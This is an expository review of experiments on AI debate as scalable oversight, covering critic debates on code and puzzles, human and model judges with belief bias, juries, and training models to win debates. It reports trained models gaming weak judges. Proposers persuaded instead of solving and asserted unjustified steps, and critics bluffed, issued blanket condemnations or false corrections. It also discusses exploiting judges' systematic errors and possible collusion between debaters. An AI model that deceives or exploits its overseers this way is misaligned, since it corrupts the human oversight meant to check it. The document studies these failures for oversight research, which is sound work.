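A debate about another programming problem shows where the gain came from. The task was to build a tree, a structure that branches from one root, with *n* nodes whose sizes add up to a given total. A node's size counts the node itself and everything that branches off from it. With three nodes, the smallest possible total is 5, which occurs when the root has size 3 and the two nodes attached to it have size 1 each. The proposer's program rejected only totals smaller than *n*, so given three nodes and a total of 3, it would output a tree even though no valid one exists.

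Without a critic, the judge tried the problem's examples and one trivial case, found no error and approved the program. In the debate, the critic argued that the lower limit was wrong. The judge worked out the correct limit, tried three nodes with a total of 3 and rejected the program.

One failing input is enough to refute the claim that a program is correct, as in the example of the two circuits. The critic can supply that input in one statement, and the judge only has to trace the program once. The coding judge's original instructions required a concrete failing input before it could reject a solution. On ARC, a critic can likewise point to an example that the proposer's rule gets wrong.

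Argument after the critic's opening statement added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues also ran debates that stopped at that point. For the three successful pairs, the judge in these short debates reached the same verdict as in the full debate on 94% to 99% of the problems, and scored 14.0 to 18.5 points higher than a judge who saw only the solution. For the larger Qwen pair, the short version cost about two cents per problem instead of six. Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant difference between one round and three. Both results concern untrained debaters, and Elasky and colleagues leave open whether rebuttals would be useful in training.

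In the complexity argument, extra rounds matter because they narrow a dispute that the judge could not settle at the start. When the first criticism already names something the judge can check, no narrowing is needed. The gains on code and puzzles are good evidence that a capable critic can help a weaker judge, but they provide little evidence about whether recursive debate works, because they would be just as large if it did not. These experiments also could not reveal much about obfuscated arguments, a concern that Elasky and colleagues say does not directly apply to their format.

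When a mathematical answer is right but a step is unjustified, the critic has no failing input to show the judge. Elasky and colleagues ran a few pilot debates on competition mathematics and published two as illustrations. In one, the critic called the reasoning sound and approved a wrong final answer. In the other, the final answer was correct, but the argument depended on an unproved claim about which sequence gives the largest value, and the critic accepted that claim without testing it. The researchers left mathematics out of the main study because a final answer can be right when the reasoning is not, and they suggest grading the reasoning in future work. A critic in such a debate would have to break the doubtful step into smaller claims until the judge could decide one of them, and neither critic tried to do this.

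## Human judges who begin with wrong beliefs

When a critic names an input that makes a program fail, the judge can run the program, so condition 3, a correct decision on the final step, is easy to meet. Many questions can't be tested this way, and the judge has to rely partly on existing beliefs. Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 about a debate in which Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. A debate follows only one line of argument, and Bob's may depend on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge rejects. The judge could then side with Alice because of belief bias before Bob has said anything.

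Irving and colleagues infer from the PSPACE argument that once judges are good enough, only the debaters' ability limits what debate can do. Whether people are good enough is an open question. If they aren't, Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to people who judge well, teaching people to judge better, or setting aside questions that people cannot judge with confidence. They also expect strong debaters to learn to influence judges' belief bias, which would help if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and do harm otherwise.

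Two groups of researchers have tested debate on this point by asking judges what they believed before the debate began.

### Claims about COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether specific claims were true. A correct general view does not always help a judge assess a specific claim. Someone who rightly believes that masks work may still wrongly reject the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones.

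In each debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, citing sources the experimenters supplied, and the judge could question them. In consultancy, one copy defended an assigned answer, which could be right or wrong. There were 448 sessions of each kind, and the judges gave a verdict before and after each session.

| Judges' views | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
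|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Overall, judges were ten points more accurate after debate than after consultancy (*p* < 0.01). Among sceptical judges the difference was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.2). Sceptical judges and the other judges began almost equally accurate, so sceptical views about the pandemic hardly predicted whether a person would be wrong about a particular claim.

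A more direct test of belief bias is how often judges who started with a wrong answer changed it. Judges who started out less than 40% confident in a wrong answer corrected it after 61.5% of debates, but those who started out at least 70% confident did so after only 33.3%. Judges in this more confident group corrected their answer after 41.9% of consultancies, which was not significantly different from the rate for deb
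ate.

Debate's advantage came mostly from judges who were right at the start. Of those who were confident in a correct answer, 13.1% abandoned it after a debate and 26.7% after a consultancy. Hearing an opponent therefore helped judges keep true beliefs when an adviser was misleading, but there is little evidence that it helped them correct false ones.

Even without an opponent, correct advisers had some advantage over wrong ones. Correct advisers changed the minds of judges who had been wrong 74.7% of the time, while wrong advisers changed the minds of judges who had been right 50.7% of the time.

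### Unfamiliar science and technology

Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which people were likely to hold weaker beliefs, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). They wrote ten pairs of statements about each of ten topics. On supersonic aircraft, participants first chose between two general statements, that people have built such aircraft or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. They then chose between a true specific statement, that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and a false one, that it funded exploratory research and gave up. People who think the aircraft never existed will tend to pick the false statement.

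Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the specific statements for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn, and the participant chose again. The study collected 507 human judgements across five procedures. Each person took part in only one session, so what they learned in one debate could not affect their verdict in another.

In the main debate condition, 38 of 92 people (41.3%) were right before the debate and 53 (57.6%) were right afterwards (*p* = .028). Nineteen people corrected a wrong answer and four gave up a right one. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change easily explained by chance, while average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

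The gain of 16 points may be an overestimate, because this group started about ten points below the other four, which all began between 50% and 52%. Two of those groups also read a debate and gave a verdict before discussing it with others. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%, but neither rise was significant by itself. Across all 324 people who answered the same question before and after a debate, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, so ten points is probably a better estimate.

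An accuracy of 58% is far from reliable when guessing gives 50%. People who began with the false general belief improved the most, from 20.0% to 44.4%, but they still chose the wrong statement more often than the right one. In training, verdicts like theirs would reward the liar more often than the honest debater. Setting aside doubtful verdicts, as Irving and colleagues suggested, helps only partly. Carro and colleagues found that judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of verdicts were that confident.

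Carro and colleagues also suggest that what people learn from a debate carries over to related questions, but their experiment gives no good evidence for or against this. They had 89 other participants read a debate about one statement and then answer a different question on the same topic. Accuracy was 58.4%, close to the 57.6% for people who answered the question they had seen debated. But 58.4% was not significantly different from guessing (*p* = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests), and the true difference between the two groups could be more than 13 points in either direction.

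Both studies test the part of condition 3 that concerns belief bias, but not on a final step. The judges chose between two complete answers after three rounds, and nobody had to split anything into subclaims. A person who cannot tell which account of American aviation policy is right may still be able to check one sentence of a regulation, so the low accuracy does not prove that people would fail at final steps. The improvement is also not evidence that splitting the question would work. Neither study locates the threshold of judging ability at which stronger debaters begin to make verdicts better instead of worse. To find it, experimenters would have to vary both how well people judge and how well the debaters argue.

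#### Believing that the AI system is right

A judge can also start out believing that an AI system knows better. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers GPT-4's answers to questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. The participants could check the answers online. After their research they were more confident in the answers, even when they were wrong.

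In an earlier experiment by the same team, 192 people answered difficult questions with the help of GPT-3.5. They were right 69% of the time, while the model alone was right 75% of the time. Others who also read one argument for each answer reached 73%, and the team found no overall advantage for either procedure. The team did not test debates with several turns. Most debate experiments avoid the problem because the judge isn't told which answer the model would give by itself. When one model proposes a solution and another criticises it, the judge does know this and may defer to the proposer.

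### Models as judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to language models that were weaker than Claude Opus 4.5. The results were mixed.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | .068 |
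| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

The loss for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. Gemma, the smallest judge in the table, went from fairly accurate to no better than guessing. Carro and colleagues think the larger models had little to gain because they already knew most of the facts from their training data. If so, some of the improvement among people may have come just from the facts the debaters mentioned, as in the reading tests.

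To imitate people with wrong beliefs, the team instructed models to hold the false general belief. Under this instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after the debate, while GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. The instruction also told the models to revise the belief if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that changes its answer may be following this part of the instruction more closely than the first, which is different from a person overcoming a conviction. Rahman and colleagues got better results with a similar method. Their models with human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the people.

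### Errors that a debater can aim for

In both studies, the experimenters chose the statements, but a debater who wants to win can look for claims that the judge is likely to get wrong. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) show in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win. They call for solutions to the problem and argue on theoretical grounds that juries might reduce it.

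Suppose the judge in the debate about primes wrongly believes that 91 is prime but is right about the other 99 numbers up to 100. Bob again traces Alice's false count to 91, but the judge now sides with Alice. A judge who is right about 99% of the possible final steps can therefore be wrong in every debate that Alice starts with this lie. Kenton and colleagues point out that convincing a model judge is often easier than solving the task. Training therefore makes such lies more likely.

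*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), proposes countering this by letting Bob overrule the judge's answers to a small share ε of the questions. In the example, he could overrule the answer for one number in a hundred. He would pick 91, and Alice's lie would fail. With debaters of unlimited ability, Alice can then win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors in an ε share of the answers.

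This protection limits what Alice can establish, much as the requirement for stable arguments does in prover-estimator debate. She can no longer establish an exact count, even a true one, because changing a single answer changes the total. She could still establish that there are at least 20 primes.

The rule must also specify which set of questions ε is a fraction of. People may be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer nearly every debate into that 1%. A very broad set, however, gives Bob too much power. If ε is 1% and the set is the numbers up to 10,000, he can overrule the judge on 100 of them, enough to cover every number up to 100. One reader of the post raised a similar objection using a harder problem, in which Bob could reject every answer relevant to the question.

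To stop Bob from inventing exceptions as he goes along, UK AISI would use cross-examination, as in the physics debates, to fix in advance which answers he would overrule. Someone could then test the saved copy on a sample of questions to check that it stays within its share. But Bob would have to work out a great deal in advance. Another reader asked how anyone could measure ε on questions without known answers. The reply was to spend more on careful answers, for instance from teams of experts, or to raise ε until the system stops being useful and then lower it a little.

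### Juries

As with the majority votes in stable arguments, a jury improves on a single judge only if its members' errors are at least partly independent. The members must also be right more often than wrong. If three judges err independently but each is right only 40% of the time, their majority is right 35.2% of the time, less often than a single judge. A jury therefore protects against the mistake about 91 only if most of its members do not make it.

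Carro and colleagues tested juries by combining verdicts they already had into 72 groups of three. The people in each group had read the same debate but had not talked to each other before giving their verdicts. The researchers counted the votes either equally or weighted by each person's confidence.

| General belief of most jurors at the start | Equal votes, before and after debate | Weighted votes, before and after debate |
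|---|---|---|
| True | 66.7% → 83.3% | 72.2% → 86.1% |
| False | 19.4% → 41.7% | 19.4% → 44.4% |
| All juries | 43.1% → 62.5% | 45.8% → 65.3% |

Both overall gains were significant (*p* = .028), and 65.3% was the highest accuracy of any human procedure. But weighting the votes improved the final result in only two more of the 72 juries than equal votes did. Equal votes raised accuracy about as much as expected if errors were independent, since three people who are each right 58.6% of the time would then reach 63% by majority.

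Juries in which most members began with the false belief still gave the wrong verdict more often than the right one. Voting corrected errors that only a few members made, but not the one that most of them shared. Discussing the debate in small groups did not help either, as people were right 63.0% of the time before talking and 62.2% afterwards.

When the judges were models, voting among three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did not significantly improve accuracy. When three copies had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, because judges in the minority tended to adopt the majority's view whether or not it was right. But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed models and personas. Carro and colleagues changed the models and personas together, so they cannot tell which made the difference, and they did not test voting by mixed panels.

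Using different models does not guarantee different errors. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models that judge whether answers are correct, the best single judge was right 89.55% of the time. The most accurate of the ten possible three-model juries drawn from the five best judges reached 89.61%. Three judges as good as the best one would have reached about 97% if their errors had been independent. The top models shared most of their mistakes, so voting could correct few of them.

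A debater trained against a jury would have reason to look for these shared mistakes. Voudouris and colleagues consider it crucial that a jury holds up against the worst claims a debater could steer towards. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments, which used statements fixed in advance, measured only how juries perform on average.

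## Training language models to win debates

The theorems about debate describe equilibrium play, but a model that has only been prompted to debate probably plays far from equilibrium. It may miss its best arguments, and it may also fail to exploit the judge's weaknesses because it hasn't been rewarded for finding them. Training the model to win debates changes both, so a judge who is right about 85% of an untrained model's solutions may be much more or much less accurate after training.

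Training also makes the accuracy of the trained model's answers the most important measure, because users see only those answers. Judge accuracy matters because it affects how often those answers are right.

### Early training on hidden stories

The first trained debaters argued about QuALITY, the reading test in which the judge cannot see the story. At Anthropic, Radhakrishnan (2023) trained versions of Claude 2 to argue for each answer without seeing the other side's argument. The debaters became more persuasive, but judges were not clearly more accurate with stronger debaters. Training the judge on questions with known answers raised its accuracy from 73.1% to 77.7%.

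In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, to debate before a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained to judge. At each turn the debater wrote two speeches for the same side, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in that side at the end of the debate. Training the debaters raised judge accuracy slightly, by about 4 percentage points (*p* < 10⁻⁶). Advisers trained without an opponent also learned to persuade the judge more often, but the judge became no more accurate.

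Refutation seems to have contributed little. Averaged over the stages of training, judges were right 77% of the time after debates and 75% of the time after reading arguments from two advisers who had never seen each other's. Debates with a single turn, in which nobody could reply, worked as well as debates with two turns. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as they had before training, so they had mostly learned to show the judge more evidence. This helps a judge who cannot see the story, so the result is little evidence of whether debate would help a judge who can see the whole problem.

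### Competition mathematics with a weaker judge

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported training a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems like those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights were kept fixed. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

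One model played both proposer and critic, and the judge decided whether the proposer's final answer was right. For comparison, the team also trained the same model in two other ways, on the judge's verdicts without a critic and on the correct answers without a judge. With debate and with the judge alone, the team used the correct answers only to measure results.

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
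|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge after a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 1 | 77.3% |

The last row shows roughly what a perfect judge could achieve. Using the correct answers instead of the judge raises peak accuracy by 77.30 − 72.63 = 4.67 points, and adding a critic raises it by 74.74 − 72.63 = 2.11 points. Debate therefore recovers 2.11 / 4.67, or about 45%, of the accuracy lost by relying on a weak judge.

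The 45% is uncertain because its denominator depends on a single run. The share would be 37% if that run had peaked one point higher and 57% if it had peaked one point lower. The team estimated a 99.87% probability that debate's peak really is higher than the peak without a critic, but they concede that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

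The trend after the peak matters more than the two points. Without a critic, accuracy fell as training continued, whereas with one it levelled off near its best value. A developer with an answer key could stop training at the peak, but debate is meant for tasks without one, where the developer would see the reward still rising and have no reason to stop.

#### A judge that does not get worse

To follow the judge's reliability, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 for a judge who is always right and about 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth. Let *a* be the number of correct solutions approved, *b* the wrong ones rejected, *c* the wrong ones approved and *d* the correct ones rejected. Then

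MCC = (*ab* − *cd*) / √((*a* + *c*)(*a* + *d*)(*b* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)).

Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge approves 70 of those and 10 of the 25 wrong ones. The judge has approved 80 solutions, and the MCC is 0.58. If the model then learns to get ten more wrong solutions approved, approvals rise to 90 and the reward goes up, but the MCC falls to 0.19 and the model still solves only 75 problems.

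Kenton and colleagues saw this pattern when there was no critic. The proposer learned to write text that persuaded the judge instead of solving the problem, and to assert steps it had not justified. One of these habits appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from around 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. The judge was not being trained, so this change came entirely from what it was reading. With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer.

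A model may also learn tricks for persuading a judge more easily than it learns mathematics. When the model was rewarded according to the correct answers, it earned much more reward on the problems it had practised than on new ones. When the judge gave the reward, the difference was small. This may be because a judge has the same weaknesses on every problem, while a mathematical technique helps with only some. The team does not claim to know the cause, but if this explanation is right, a few problems on which a trick works could be enough to teach the model to use it everywhere.

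Debate provides this protection but took longer to reach its peak. To keep training stable with two players, the team made each update four times smaller, and only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems.

#### The critic needs a word limit

The critic gains from every rejection, even of a correct solution. In early trials without a length limit, critiques grew longer and longer, the critic won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. The judge gave too much weight to long critiques, a bias that judges in the reading tests had also shown.

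Limiting each critique to 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. But a word limit also prevents the critic from explaining a subtle error properly. That is a serious drawback for the harder problems debate is meant for, where the honest side may need space to make its case.

Telling the critic to be honest made no difference to how it ended up behaving. One version of its instructions called it an "Honest Broker" and asked it to confirm correct solutions, while another asked for the strongest evidence against every solution. With either version, the critic rarely conceded, and it quibbled about the wording of problems as well as pointing out real gaps in the reasoning.

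Kenton and colleagues accept a critic that lies, because nobody uses its output after training. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues one side as well as possible regardless of the facts. But they were disappointed by the critiques, which mixed specific objections with shallow attempts to pressure the judge.

The reward also overrode instructions to be dishonest. When the team told the proposer to give wrong answers, its accuracy started much lower but climbed to about the same peak as before. Even with a weakened judge and a critic told to mislead that judge, the proposer learned to solve the problems. As the team says, this is a mild test, because the model was instructed to be wrong and had no settled aim of its own. Two debaters that shared such an aim could cooperate to fool the judge, and the theory gives no guarantee unless both are trying to win.

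#### Whether training had reached an equilibrium

Two players can keep a steady win rate while both improve at the same pace, so the team tested for learning by matching each version of the proposer against slightly earlier and slightly later versions of the critic. The proposer kept improving until about 40% of the way through training and the critic until about 25%. After that, neither had a consistent advantage over its opponent's recent versions, and there was no sign that they were repeatedly abandoning and readopting old strategies.

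This is closer to the theory than any experiment with untrained debaters. It still does not show an equilibrium, which requires that no strategy does better, including strategies that training did not find. The result also holds only when critiques are kept short. Without a length limit, the critic had a strategy that won whether or not it was right.

### A rebuttal for a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words, too few for it to solve most of the problems itself. Without a critic, the proposer learned to exploit this judge very quickly. Adding a critique slowed this, and adding a rebuttal from the proposer slowed it further. With both, the proposer became nearly as accurate as one trained with the stronger judge and a critique alone.

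With the stronger judge, a rebuttal had brought no benefit. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about debates between untrained models, found that removing the rebuttals also barely changed the judge's score for the pairs of models that debate had helped. The post warns against concluding that rebuttals would be useless in training, and the new result justifies that caution. An untrained critic may seldom make the false accusations that rebuttals are needed to answer, but rewarding a critic for every rejection encourages it to learn to make them.

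The transcripts are less encouraging, because the critic relied largely on bluffs against the weakened judge and the proposer responded with persuasion tactics of its own. Still, the judge focused more on the mathematics than it had with a critique alone. The rebuttal may have helped by adding more of the stronger model's reasoning, as the theory would suggest, but it also meant that the critic no longer had the last word. The experiment does not separate these two effects.

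### Critics that know the answer but cannot get it across

A critic could stop improving because it cannot tell right solutions from wrong ones, or because it can tell but fails to persuade the judge. To find out which, Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time using the correct answers. In one version, the critic acted as the judge and they rewarded it for classifying the solution correctly, which it learned to do reasonably well. In the other, they rewarded it when the frozen judge reached the correct verdict after reading what it wrote, and it improved only slowly.

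The critic therefore had knowledge that it could not convey to the judge. The judge may have been too unlikely to change its initial verdict, or its verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from. The team left identifying the cause to later work.

The task's rules also made it hard to persuade the judge, who had to decide whether the final answer was right. A solution with a faulty step can still reach the right answer, so even after a critic exposed the fault, the judge had to solve the problem. In the programming debates described earlier, by contrast, one failing input was enough to refute a program. A recursive debate is supposed to end in a similarly small point that the judge can check, but this experiment did not require anyone to split a claim into subclaims.

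### Better answers from a judge that rejects too many

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, but the judge did much worse. They trained Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, on the harder problems in a standard collection of competition mathematics. The judge was Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In the longer of their two formats, the proposer gave a solution, the critic attacked it, the proposer replied, and the critic responded once more.

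The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose throughout training. It ended above that of a proposer trained without a critic and below that of one trained on the correct answers, the same order as in the Google DeepMind experiment. But after about 50 updates, the judge's own accuracy dropped sharply. The critic had learned to condemn every proposal in harsh terms, which persuaded the judge to reject correct solutions.

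A poor judge could still train a better proposer because the training method generates eight debates about each problem and reinforces the solutions that score above their group's average. A judge that approves only 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones still rewards correct solutions more often over many problems. The training signal disappears only if the judge rejects correct and wrong solutions equally often.

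Wrongly approving solutions is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting them. A judge who rejects too many correct solutions gives the proposer less to learn from, while one who can be persuaded to approve wrong solutions rewards the proposer for being persuasive. When there was no critic in the Gemini experiment, accuracy fell because the judge approved wrong solutions. A critic rewarded for rejections pushes the judge towards rejecting too much instead, which may explain why proposers improved in both experiments even though only one judge stayed reliable.

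The evidence for this comparison is thin. Wells and colleagues published runs with only one random seed and had put more effort into the debate instructions than the baseline instructions. Debate no longer had a visible advantage when a copy of Qwen3-30B replaced Llama as judge, because that judge could classify solutions almost perfectly from the start. Kenton and colleagues add that the model could already solve most of the problems, and think this is why Wells and colleagues limited how much it could write, which left room for improvement. The runs also lasted only around 100 updates, and longer training might have made the judge's verdicts uninformative.

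Wells and colleagues attribute the critic's behaviour to the rules, under which the critic always gains from a rejection and speaks last. They suggest penalising the critic when the proposer can show that a criticism is spurious, or having both sides write their closing statements at the same time. They do not know whether these changes would make the game robust or whether the critic would find a new way to win after each one.

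### Selecting the best of many samples instead of training

Training runs are expensive, and a bad result may come from either the debate rules or the training settings. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), working with the research group Arcadia Alignment, tried to avoid these problems by leaving the models unchanged and selecting among many samples. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, about 52,500 texts in all. A weaker model then estimated the probability that the solution in each complete debate was correct.

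In best-of-*n* selection, a player draws *n* texts at random from its pool and keeps the one that does best with the judge. If the pool holds *N* texts ranked from worst (1) to best (*N*), the text with rank *k* is chosen with probability

(*k*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions, a random choice picks the top-scoring one 2% of the time, best-of-10 picks it 18% of the time and best-of-20 picks it 33% of the time. The researchers first let the critic select the most damaging critiques of every solution. They scored each solution by how well it withstood those critiques, let the proposer select a solution using the scores, and checked how often the selected solution was correct. Because each player has its own *n*, they could strengthen one without changing the other.

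The 28 test questions were programming problems, puzzles from ARC-AGI, and theorems to prove in Lean. When the proposer chose its answers by the judge's approval, without a critic, its accuracy on the programming problems fell as the judge's approval rose. On ARC-AGI, the same method raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critic reversed the decline on the programming problems. Adding a rebuttal further improved accuracy on the programming problems and ARC-AGI, but lowered it on the Lean proofs, where letting the proposer reason at greater length worked better than debate.

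Strengthening the critic, however, had no detectable effect on accuracy. An ordinary critique, written by a model prompted only to attack the solution, helped as much overall as one selected from ten. If this carries over to real training, most of debate's benefit comes from having a critic at all, and competition between improving opponents adds little. That would fit poorly with the theory, which assumes both sides play as well as possible.

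Arcadia Alignment does not consider the question settled. Stronger selection relies on fewer samples, which makes the estimates noisier, and the method could easily miss a small benefit. The average also hides differences between questions. A stronger critic helped on five of the ten programming problems, because it could find an input that made the program fail. On another, even the strongest critic could not find such an input, and strengthening the critic made the results worse.

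#### A wrong correction that wins

In one published example, a program had to solve a problem about a walker who moves at random along the branches of a star until every point has been visited. The program used a formula that someone might have guessed from the sample answer. A weak critique covered several small cases but contained no contradiction, and it left the judge with a 59% probability that the program was correct. A stronger critique said that the right answer for a star with two branches of one point each was 4, while the formula gives 6, and the judge's probability dropped to zero.

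The right answer is 5. The walker starts in the middle of three points in a row and reaches one end in one step, after which crossing to the other end takes four steps on average. The program was wrong, so the judge's verdict was correct, but the calculation that persuaded it was also wrong. This judge had to answer in a single word, without writing out any reasoning. If a critic can win with a false correction when the program is wrong, it might also win that way when the program is correct.

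#### Why a fixed critic may not be enough

Early trials by Kenton and colleagues point in the opposite direction from the null result. Training with a fixed, existing model as the critic went no better than training without a critic, and sometimes worse. They conclude that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. They describe the trials only briefly, so they are weak evidence too.

Both results could be correct. Best-of-*n* selection treats each question separately, so it cannot discover a trick that works on all of them. Over many problems, a model in training can learn which errors a fixed critic tends to miss, though a critic that is also training may learn to catch them. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limitation of selection and plans to compare its method with full training runs. It considers success under selection necessary but not sufficient for a set of rules to work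 in training.

### An attempt to train a prover and an estimator

None of these experiments used the protocols designed to withstand obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou tried one such protocol, prover-estimator debate, in which the estimator gives a probability for each subclaim and the prover looks for a mistaken estimate. They report that training failed and attribute this to a mismatch between what the protocol rewards and what models can learn by gradual adjustment.

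The experiments used Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters, which are very small by the standards of 2026. The questions came from QuALITY, but here the estimator could read the story. At the end of each debate, GPT-5-mini or Gemini Flash 2.0 decided whether the final subclaim was true. The judge was therefore stronger than either debater, whereas debate is meant for judges who are weaker than the debaters.

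In line with one of the theory's recommendations, the estimator was updated after every round of debates and the prover only after every fifth. But the smallest model trained for at most 100 rounds, so its prover was updated at most about 20 times. The eight-billion-parameter model took four days to complete 120 rounds.

Neither player learned much. The researchers scored the estimator by the squared difference between its probability and the truth, so always answering 50% would score 0.25 and a perfect answer would score 0. The estimator's scores kept fluctuating, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the estimates stayed close to 50% at every level. The prover's average reward was mostly negative for the smallest model and close to zero for the larger ones.

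Guan and Hou say in their summary that the models converged to degenerate strategies, some of which exploited the estimator's weaknesses. Their measurements do not support the claim of exploitation. The distance between the prover's behaviour and the original model's hardly changed during training, and they note that a prover with no training would probably have done about the same. The experiment therefore shows a failure to learn rather than learned exploitation.

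It also did not meet the conditions under which the theorem promises anything.

| What the theorem needs | What happened in the experiment |
|---|---|
| A way of splitting the claim into relevant subclaims | The prover invented the subclaims, which drifted away from the original claim |
| A conclusion that survives small errors in the subclaims | Nobody measured this |
| An estimator that has adapted to the prover | The estimates did not steadily improve |
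| A reliable verdict on the final step | The rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

The protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues starts with a given method for splitting a claim and a given measure of the claim's stability. Guan and Hou tried to meet the stability requirement by having the judge check each final subclaim several times and take a majority vote. This makes the verdict on each subclaim more reliable, but it does not make the conclusion less sensitive to an error in any of them.

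Guan and Hou also used a different reward, training the estimator directly on the judge's labels for the subclaims instead of making it lose whatever the prover gained. This should have made the estimator's task easier, since it received the answers it was supposed to estimate, but it still made little progress. The models were probably too weak to assess statements about a long story, in which case changing the incentives would not have helped.

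Guan and Hou argue that the failures are structural and not a matter of scale, but they also list the small models, limited computing power and poor subclaims among the likely causes. They propose to separate these explanations in stages. Experimenters would first make sure the judge's verdicts are consistent, then train the estimator alone on a clean set of subclaims, and train the two players together only once the estimator's probabilities are reliable. Finally, they would test the protocol on the problem it was designed for, long arguments that contain a deliberately hidden flaw. Guan and Hou's own debates were shallow and contained no such flaws, so they don't show whether a trained estimator could handle an obfuscated argument.

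## Which of the theory's conditions the experiments met

Guan and Hou took their protocol from the theory, but their experiment met few of the conditions the theorem requires. The table shows which of the complexity argument's five conditions each of the main experiments met. The experimenters did not assess their own work this way, so the entries are judgements, and some are open to dispute.

Condition 2 counts as met only if the debaters split a claim and then disputed one part of it. A question that they could have split but didn't is not enough. "Untested" means that the experiment's design could not have shown whether the condition holds.

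| Experiment | 1. Too hard even in full view | 2. Splits into steps | 3. Correct final step | 4. Enough rounds | 5. Nearly optimal play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, digits | No | No | Untested | Untested | Nearly |
| Barnes and colleagues, physics | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful | No |
| Parrish and colleagues, stories on screen | No | No | Untested | Untested | No |
| Michael and colleagues, hidden stories | No | No | Mostly | Mostly | No |
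| Khan and colleagues, hidden stories | No | No | Mostly | Yes | Partly |
| Kenton and colleagues in 2024, visible problems | Partly | No | Often not | Untested | No |
| Carro and colleagues, unfamiliar science | Doubtful | No | Untested | Untested | No |
| Elasky and colleagues, code and puzzles | Yes on puzzles, partly on code | No | For three of five pairs | Yes | No |
| Kenton and colleagues in 2026, trained on mathematics | Partly | No | Partly | Untested | Partly |
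| Guan and Hou, prover and estimator | No | Attempted | Doubtful | Untested | No |

Only the physics debates used a question that was too hard for the judge even with nothing hidden, and had debaters split their claims into parts and argue one part in more detail. They failed condition 5 because neither debater could find the flaw in some arguments. This failure is a finding rather than a design fault. Conditions 3 and 4 remain in doubt because the team published no count of verdicts and had expanded less than half of its honest argument about the streetcar at around 30 claims.

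The digit game nearly met condition 5 because it used a search program. But its debaters only revealed pixels, so the experiment shows the effect of strong play in a game without arguments.

In the entries for hidden stories under conditions 3 and 4, the judge's final step is to weigh the quotations. Michael and colleagues traced most wrong verdicts in human debates to missing evidence or stopping early, so misreading the available evidence seems to have been a less common cause.

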